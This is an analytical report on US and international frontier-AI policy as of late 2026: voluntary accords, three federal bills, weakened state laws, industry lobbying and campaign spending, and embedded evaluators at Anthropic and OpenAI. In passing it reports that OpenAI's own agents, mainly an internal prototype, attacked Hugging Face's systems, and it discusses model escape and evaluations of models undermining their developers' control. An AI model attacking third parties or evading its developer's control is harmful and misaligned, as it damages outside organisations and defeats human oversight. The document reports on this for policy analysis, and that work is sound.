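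The dates still make the accord more useful than a promise to improve safety at some point. On January 1, a journalist can ask each company which auditor it has hired, and a refusal to answer would be embarrassing. Semafor reported that the meeting "adds heft" to what it called a nonbinding agreement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

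A voluntary promise can also create legal risk indirectly. American consumer-protection and securities laws forbid many kinds of misleading statement, so a company that falsely claimed to have passed an audit could be in more legal danger than one that openly missed the deadline. Companies therefore have a reason to be honest about the accord, and perhaps to promise as little as possible. WilmerHale advises them to think carefully before making a voluntary promise and to check that it matches what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

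### Does a developer need permission to release a model?

The federal government's informal influence over releases may be stronger than anything in the accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

They cite no statute that gives the administration this power, but the government has other leverage. Export-control law lets the Commerce Department restrict technology exports, which could support a limit on foreign access to a model, though not a general rule about domestic releases. Federal agencies are also large customers, and a developer that ignored their objections would risk losing contracts.

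Some people think the government's present position is fairly strong. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote in October that a draft law Anthropic had been circulating would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. If so, the law could leave the public less protected than it is now by existing powers and political pressure.

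Informal approval can affect a developer's profits as much as a licence does, since the developer earns nothing from a model's customers while it waits. But developers can't be sure in advance what they have to prove, and officials can treat a favoured company more gently than its rivals. The current administration or a new one could also end the practice without a vote in Congress.

### Three federal bills

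By early December, Congress had three serious proposals to put federal oversight into law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table lists the main differences that Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Lori Trahan, a House Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Senate Democrat | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, House Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a House Republican |
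| **Who tests** | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| **Control over releases** | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards. | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model. | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release. |
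| **Limits on the pace of progress** | None directly | None directly | The regulator can require limits on how fast capabilities grow. |

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the much longer Great American AI Act, which Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published as a draft in June. They and four colleagues introduced the shorter bill on July 23, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That version imposed heavier duties on larger developers, including risk-management plans, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised version.

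Federal penalties could be much higher than the states'. IAPP reports that the June draft would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting a month could then cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. Even at the maximum rate, the violation would have to last 500 days before the fines matched the $500 million gain in the example.

The same draft would have required large developers to undergo audits twice a year and would have shielded the auditors from liability. The shield might persuade more firms to enter a new and risky line of work, but it would also remove one reason for auditors to be thorough, because nobody could sue them for missing a danger.

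#### Approval under MONITOR

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Its licensing system keeps a model off the market until the developer gets approval. Under FRONTIER, by contrast, a model can go on sale unless the government decides to stop it, so an official who is unsure or short of staff will probably let it through.

A slow regulator could therefore do as much commercial damage as a strict one. MONITOR relies on outside organisations to run the tests, which might shorten the wait, but only if enough of them are competent.

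#### Standards, liability and pace under SAFE

The SAFE AI Act differs most from current law. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by keeping a powerful model for its own research.

Government evaluators don't have to please customers, but the federal government would need to find enough qualified evaluators. The law firm WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how recent changes in leadership and staff have affected the capacity and independence of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. If the centre has too few experts, it could become as dependent on developers as the FAA was on Boeing.

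SAFE would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under this rule, Hugging Face could presumably have claimed its losses from OpenAI after the break-in. Liability also covers accidents that no inspector predicted, but it is weaker for the largest disasters because, as described earlier, a company can't pay more than it has.

The proposal on pace is the most unusual. The regulator could require a developer to set limits on how quickly its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it uses to develop them, and to keep to those limits. It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and his colleagues think would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

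In the two-company race, a limit on pace shrinks the lead a company can gain by rushing, so each company has less reason to rush. But foreign developers would be free to continue, and someone would have to decide how to measure growth in capability, which OpenAI and Anthropic already disagree about.

The sponsors' earlier outline adds civil penalties and emergency orders against models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so these provisions may change.

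### Information, conduct and payoff

The next table sorts the current rules and the three bills by what they require. The last column lists only consequences written into the rule, such as a fine or a lost sale, and leaves out bad publicity.

| | Information | Conduct | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and code** | Document models, summarise training data, report serious incidents | Evaluate models, reduce risks, secure models | Fines of up to 3% of sales, possible withdrawal from the market |
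| **State laws** | Publish frameworks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Follow the company's own framework | Fines capped at $1 million to $3 million |
| **White House accord** | Hire an outside auditor, announce a plan for controls, hold a board review | Form a safety team, adopt the company's own minimum standards | None |
| **FRONTIER, revised** | Undergo independent evaluation | Obey an order to hold back a dangerous model | Lost sales if the government blocks the model |
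| **MONITOR** | Undergo independent evaluation | Get approval before release | Lost sales until the model is approved |
| **SAFE, draft** | Report incidents, publish frameworks, admit government evaluators | Meet federal standards, keep human oversight, stay within limits on pace | Civil penalties, liability for harm, lost sales if the government blocks the model |

The entries under "conduct" differ in who writes the standard. Under the state laws and the accord, the company writes its own, and even under the EU's code it proposes its own limit on risk. A developer under pressure from rivals can therefore promise less and still comply. SAFE would let the government set the standard, so a company couldn't lower it by revising its policy.

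The binding rules mainly restrict what developers may conceal. A developer in California can't lawfully publish one framework and follow another, and the EU's AI Office can request evidence that companies would rather keep from their competitors. But of the rules already in force, only the EU's carry a penalty that might outweigh the profit from an early release, and the Commission has only recently gained the power to impose it.

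### When could stronger rules start?

Congress has proposed far more AI laws than it has passed. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the full House for a vote by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

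None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, which may reduce a long-running obstacle to federal legislation. Earlier federal proposals lost the support of many safety groups because they would have overridden state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to FAI, a think tank that otherwise praised the bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September Senate draft included a similar override, alongside a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models.

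That leaves states free to act first. According to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), California's governor signed two of four further AI bills in September, which together covered independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats and children's use of chatbots. Developers might have to comply with several states' laws at once, but they couldn't use a weak federal law to avoid a stricter state one.

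SAFE, the strongest bill, would also be slow to take effect. Most of its provisions wouldn't begin until 18 months after it became law, so even if it were signed in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. A regulator needs some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards. In the meantime, the main new restraint would be the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders, but to use it, someone would have to recognise the danger before most of the new testing had begun.

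## Do the companies shape the rules meant to restrain them?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or rule comes to serve the industry it should restrain. Frontier AI developers employ many of the people who could best advise legislators on the technology, and those developers have the most to lose from a strict rule.

Companies can influence a law without capturing it, and their influence may improve it, as when a legislator drops a clause after a company points out that it can't work. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that anyone who alleges capture should show that the industry acted to change a policy, that the policy moved toward what the industry wanted, and that it moved away from the public interest. Letters and drafts can often settle the first two points, but people usually still disagree about the third.

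### Five routes to influence

| Route | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Lobbying** | A company gives officials arguments, evidence and draft text. | Anthropic circulated its own federal bill in Congress. |
| **Campaign money** | Donors help friendly candidates and threaten hostile ones. | AI investors and executives funded groups in the 2026 elections. |
| **Control of expertise** | Officials rely on a company for the facts and come to see the problem as it does. | The FAA relied on Boeing's account of the 737 MAX. |
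| **Movement of staff** | Officials come from the industry or hope to work there later. | Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, used to work for Scale AI, which sells training data to developers. |
| **Burdens on smaller rivals** | A large company can afford a rule that a small one can't. | A costly test costs a start-up as much as it costs OpenAI. |

A regulator can hire from the industry without becoming lenient. Paul Christiano led a safety team at OpenAI and spent years warning about AI before he became head of AI safety at the US government's testing centre in 2024. Banning such hires would also deprive the government of expertise it badly needs.

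The burden on smaller rivals depends on how legislators write the rule. If compliance cost every developer $5 million a year, it would take half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million, but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's sales at their latest pace. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a technology adviser, writes that a ten-person start-up couldn't comply, and compares such rules to letting drug companies design the approval process for generic versions of their own drugs. However, the strictest duties in California and New York apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for which $5 million is less than 1%.

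Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case. Developers can't recall the copies, so a rule requiring them to be able to withdraw a dangerous model could prevent companies of any size from releasing models openly.

### The bill Anthropic wrote

In June 2026, Amodei publicly proposed that the government be able to block any model whose risk was unacceptable. Anthropic later circulated a draft bill privately in Congress that would make blocking a model much harder than under his proposal. Politico published the draft on October 16.

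Under the draft, the danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, and had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It also had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster over the next few years is an expected loss of $10 billion, but a court might well decide that the danger wasn't imminent.

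To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. According to Hashim, the court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale.

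Evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. New York's garages competed in much the same way even though their prices were fixed.

The draft would also override state laws on AI disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. The FRONTIER Act had a similar clause, but Anthropic's version would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so any stricter rule would need another act of Congress.

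Anthropic had a reasonable motive for wanting a court involved. The Trump administration had restricted foreign access to one of its models in June, and an official with unchecked power to block releases could use safety as a pretext to punish a company. Hashim thinks this concern explains much of the draft, which he says has better provisions than FRONTIER on security, escaped models and automated research. But a law could protect companies from arbitrary officials without making the government win in court first. For example, it could let the department suspend a release for two weeks and require a court's approval for anything longer.

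After days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Anthropic had asked for less in private than its chief executive had proposed in public, and it made some concessions once outsiders could read the text. The draft was never law, so it can't show regulatory capture.

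Anthropic may also have slowed a separate bill. In October, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with the company had put a bipartisan Senate agreement on hold. Nobody can judge whether the delay helped the public without knowing whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill.

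### How two state bills changed

Lobbying is easier to trace in the case of California's SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill than SB 53, because a company's requests and the resulting amendments are both public. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans and to keep the ability to shut a model down. In July 2024, Anthropic wrote to legislators that it would support the bill if they changed it, and in August they adopted several of its suggestions.

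| | Before the August amendments | After them |
|---|---|---|
| **Penalties** | The attorney general could seek them for poor safety practices before any harm occurred. | The attorney general generally had to wait for harm or an imminent threat, but could still ask a court to order a company to stop. |
| **Required level of care** | "Reasonable assurance" that the model wouldn't cause a catastrophe | "Reasonable care" to prevent one |
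| **Oversight** | A new state Frontier Model Division | No new division |

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said he had accepted some of Anthropic's proposals, so the company did influence it. It is less clear whether the public lost as a result. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, and that the state should punish bad outcomes instead of prescribing methods. That argument is fair for ordinary accidents but weaker for a catastrophe, which could leave a company unable to pay. The amendments also removed the threat of a fine at the stage when it could still have changed such a company's behaviour.

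Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Although Wiener had weakened the bill, OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

New York's RAISE Act also became weaker before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later violations. It also barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to changes. The final version cut the maximum fines by 90% and dropped the ban on releasing such models.

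Even the original fines were tiny compared with a large developer's sales, so losing the ban probably matters more than reducing the fines. The companies' responsibility is harder to establish than in California, because Hochul was also under pressure from a federal government hostile to state AI laws. Other measures have been softened with even less evidence that companies were responsible. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, the order on AI and cybersecurity that President Trump signed in June 2026 retreated from stricter oversight, but this doesn't prove that companies lobbied for the change.

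### What did the campaign money buy?

AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). They spent it through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Most of the money came from two opposing networks.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
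|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| **Prominent backers** | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; Amodei, who gave $1 million |
| **Spending on Alex Bores** | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

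Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First in February, when its opponents were planning to spend $125 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit tied to the network on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for a group's other work can free its remaining money for campaigns.

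The safety side probably outspent its opponents. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October and had raised nothing in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected. Meanwhile, newer safety groups were announcing millions of dollars in donations and spending.

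Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary in New York City and finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation". Leading the Future, which opposed Bores, defeated him but didn't get a friendlier candidate. Public First lost its most expensive race, though Lasher shared much of its position.

By Sledge's count, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The most Leading the Future spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost.

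A group can make its record look better by backing candidates who are certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, so a count of its winners would be a poor measure of its power.

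The losses don't prove that voters punished AI money, either. Democrats won by wide margins across the country, and *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. The results may matter more to politicians, who had feared that the industry could end their careers. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) predicts that members of Congress will fear the industry less and pass a stronger law than FRONTIER. Hashim favours such a law, though, and President Trump would still have to sign it.

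Political spending is still cheap compared with what a rule could cost. Suppose a mandatory month of testing would cost a developer $500 million. A $25 million campaign against the rule would pay for itself if it cut the rule's chance of passing by more than five percentage points. One bad election is unlikely to end such spending.

### Why would a company ask for rules?

Leading the Future's donors paid to keep regulation light, as the theory of regulatory capture would predict. Anthropic and OpenAI have puzzled people more, because both have asked for binding rules. Common explanations are that their leaders may fear the technology, may want to ease the race through a rule that also binds their rivals, or may want to burden smaller companies and makers of open-weight models.

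Some evidence could help to separate these motives.

| | Fear of the danger | Relief from the race | Advantage over rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepting a cost alone** | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| **Whom the rule should cover** | Anyone with a dangerous model | Close competitors | Small and open-weight developers, even those with weak models |
| **A strict rule for the largest developers only** | In favour | In favour | Against |

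Anthropic held back Mythos and OpenAI paused training before any law required it, which supports the first explanation, though neither gave up much revenue. Anthropic also dropped its general promise to pause and gave competition as a reason, which supports the second.

The case for the third rests largely on who would gain. In September 2026, four leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX) endorsed a possible pause. According to Olson (2026) in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, David Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead. Cheap Chinese open-weight models are also taking some of the leaders' customers. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that American developers are warning of danger just as this competition grows.

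The timing is weak evidence against Anthropic because the company published its first safety policy in 2023, before it had much of a lead to protect. The details of proposed rules are more useful evidence, but they can support either side. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which Sacks considers a burden on smaller developers, would probably also cover more of Anthropic's own models than a threshold of 10²⁶ would.

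Anthropic's draft bill doesn't fit any of the three explanations well. It would have made every developer's models hard to block, including those of careless rivals and open-weight developers, so it would have done little to reduce the danger, slow the race or handicap competitors. Fear of its own government would better explain why Anthropic wrote it. A more generous reading is that Anthropic wrote what it thought a Republican Congress might pass.

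People within a company can also disagree about regulation. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules while its president was among the largest donors to a group that wanted light ones, and its staff then pushed him to withdraw some of the money. A single person can also have mixed motives. Gavin Baker, a technology investor who opposes concentrating control over AI, told his followers that Amodei was surely sincere about his proposals and that they would also be good for Anthropic's business.

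Even honest executives tend to recommend rules that their own company can follow, and they may not notice how those rules affect a different kind of business, so critics don't need to prove bad faith. The companies can reply that a rule can be good even if its author profits from it. The author's motive matters little if the rule reduces the danger, spares small firms and binds its author as tightly as everyone else. A pause that applied only to the leading companies and let smaller developers catch up would be a good test of motive, because a company seeking mainly to protect its lead would refuse it.

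Accusations of regulatory capture can also serve an industry's interests. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* reports that a draft order from late 2025 blamed state AI laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The draft aimed to override those laws, which Leading the Future's donors also wanted.

### When politicians control the regulator

A regulator can lose its independence to the government as well as to companies. The US testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, belongs to the Commerce Department. In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had become involved in running it. They said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

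The centre was already weak. In April, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been standing in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's and less than half of what the two campaign networks spent on Bores.

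The informal arrangement may become permanent. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

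Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry, which it wants to see grow. It could also use a harsh finding against a company it dislikes. Supporters of the move think the centre would gain influence and perhaps money by being closer to the president. They have a point, since a testing body can't restrain companies if nobody listens to it. OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for the centre, which is hard to explain as an attempt to weaken oversight.

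The new reporting line gives the White House a chance to interfere, but it doesn't show that anyone has changed a result. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't compare its scientists' findings with the government's actions. All three main federal bills would give the Commerce Department new powers over frontier models, so whoever controls the department's experts could influence which models reach the market. Congress could reduce that risk by giving the centre's director a fixed term and requiring the centre to publish its findings by a deadline, with secrets removed.

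## Should openness come before regulation?

Legislators get most of their facts about frontier AI from developers, and the US testing centre that could give them an independent assessment has stopped publishing. Some people conclude that governments should first get developers to be more open and work with outside researchers, and leave binding rules until later.

Those who want openness before regulation argue that good rules require knowledge, and that developers hold most of it. They say developers will share it more freely if nobody threatens to punish them for what it shows. A law passed too early could also force every company to follow a mistaken rule for years.

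People use the argument that openness should come first to support two different policies. One relies on companies to share information voluntarily. The other makes disclosure compulsory but postpones any rules on how companies build, test or release models. Compulsory disclosure is a binding rule, so supporters of the second policy are arguing about which rules should come first.

Some rules need little new knowledge. A legislature can protect whistleblowers, or have a public body assign evaluators to companies, without understanding what happens inside a model. The case for waiting is stronger for a rule that defines which models are too dangerous to release.

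Developers also know less than the argument assumes. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). During those four days, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

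### Does the threat of punishment keep developers quiet?

Aviation offers some evidence that people report more when they are safe from punishment. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. Pilots and other aviation staff have filed well over a million reports. But the waiver is valuable only because the FAA could otherwise suspend a pilot's licence, so an AI developer that faces no penalty would gain nothing from a similar promise.

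Developers also keep secrets from their rivals, which is why Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's October assessment. A government promise not to regulate Anthropic would not have removed this reason for secrecy.

Some openness came before regulation was much of a threat. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a review of one of its risk reports.

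However, the biggest improvements in openness came after developers came under more pressure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. The Hugging Face attack and widespread public alarm followed. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. This timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers open up most when governments leave them alone, though it doesn't prove that pressure caused the change.

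### Four kinds of openness

"Openness" can mean several things, and they affect a company's incentives differently.

| | How it could restrain commercial pressure | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Publishing safety practices** | Customers, investors and courts can compare a company's promises with its conduct. | The company chooses which facts to publish and how to describe them. |
| **Reporting incidents** | Accidents damage the company's reputation, and rivals learn how to prevent them. | The company may not notice an accident, or may tell the victims late. |
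| **Admitting outside evaluators** | People with no stake in the company's sales can check its claims. | The company sets the terms and can withdraw its permission. |
| **Releasing model weights or research** | Cheap alternatives reduce the profit from being first, and anyone can study the model. | Nobody can recall the copies, and rivals catch up sooner. |

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how a published document can be accurate and still give readers the wrong impression. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators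 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Readers of the public report would have had little reason to suspect this without an outside evaluator.

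Giving outside evaluators access to a developer's secrets creates a security risk, because the evaluators become targets themselves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

### Why Amodei stopped asking only for transparency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei defends putting openness first in 2023 and 2024, but argues for now moving on. His defence relies on Collingridge's dilemma and on an older point associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated tradeoffs. Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but not exactly how such dangers would appear or how best to test for them. It therefore supported disclosure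 laws, hoping that legislators would later use the evidence to write more precise rules.

His best evidence comes from Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy. When the company gave itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, he writes, the likely result was that unimportant ones took up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest dangers weren't on the list. A company can rewrite its own policy more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law, but that flexibility also let Anthropic drop its general promise to pause.

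By June 2026, Amodei thought that transparency was no longer enough. The main reason he gave was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back in April because of its hacking ability. He expected serious biological risks to follow soon, and he called for mandatory tests and for the government to have the power to block releases.

The disclosures of those years influenced the rules that exist now. Developers had been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily since 2023, and the EU's code of practice and the laws in California and New York now require them. Legislators could also see from the early frameworks what they might leave out. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked four kinds of danger, including a model's ability to persuade people. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025, but a law that had copied the original list might still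 require companies to test for it.

But the new laws also copied the frameworks' main weakness, which is that each developer largely sets its own limits. Disclosure also didn't reveal the dangers that Amodei now wants the government to test for. OpenAI's 2023 framework already covered hacking, biological weapons and models that act on their own. Amodei changed his mind because of Mythos, which Anthropic learned about by building and testing it. California's disclosure law was then only about three months old, so there had been hardly any time to learn from compulsory disclosure.

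Amodei also attributes the delay to politics, saying that most policymakers and companies didn't yet take the danger seriously and that transparency laws "felt like all that was possible". That may well be true, and it explains why Anthropic asked for so little, but it doesn't show that so little was the right amount. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required safety plans and the ability to shut models down, and neither requirement would have been obsolete by 2026. The years of disclosure improved some details of regulation, but legislators could have adopted some useful rules without waiting for them.

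### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to see a model mainly when it was finished. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late to catch failures like the Hugging Face attack. The danger also depends on a company's monitoring and its response to warnings, which nobody can judge by testing the model alone.

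An embedded evaluator works inside the company, watches models during training and talks to the people who build them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to get such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six people workspace and company equipment. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

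The terms vary a good deal. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with Transluce's at OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the conditions of Transluce's pilot in unusual detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Length** | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |
| **Access** | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models, selected internal tests and records of past runs |
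| **Redaction** | Anthropic can require it, and METR can say that it did. | OpenAI can request it, and Transluce can say whether it affected the conclusions. |
| **Publication** | Anthropic can't veto a report. | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
| **Payment** | METR's policy is to take no fee, though it accepts free use of models. | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs. |
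| **Who can end it** | Anthropic | It expires unless OpenAI agrees to continue. |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic has no veto, which is a real improvement on OpenAI's right to approve METR's post in June. But a company with broad powers to redact can still leave the public with a conclusion and little evidence for it.

OpenAI's restriction on internal models is more serious. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that did most to drive the attack was an internal prototype OpenAI never intended to release. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could not tell the public, though it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the full report.

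Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

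Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say OpenAI hasn't provided it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious concern might keep quiet. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

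Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but he agrees it falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent assessment, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Anthropic's financial ties to its evaluator create a clearer conflict of interest. Its first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company that is also the largest business user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic pays for the work directly, though it says pooled or government money would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A polluter in Gujarat that hired its own auditor created the same conflict on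 a much smaller scale.

### Why do bank supervisors work?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, thinks the comparison leaves out the most important part. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose huge fines. Without those powers, he expects the industry to capture its evaluators, much as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen failed to act as a check on Enron.

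Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and top engineers can earn far more. He predicts that an evaluator who works alongside them for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If developers match the salary, the evaluators will depend on the people they are supposed to check. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that METR is understaffed and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

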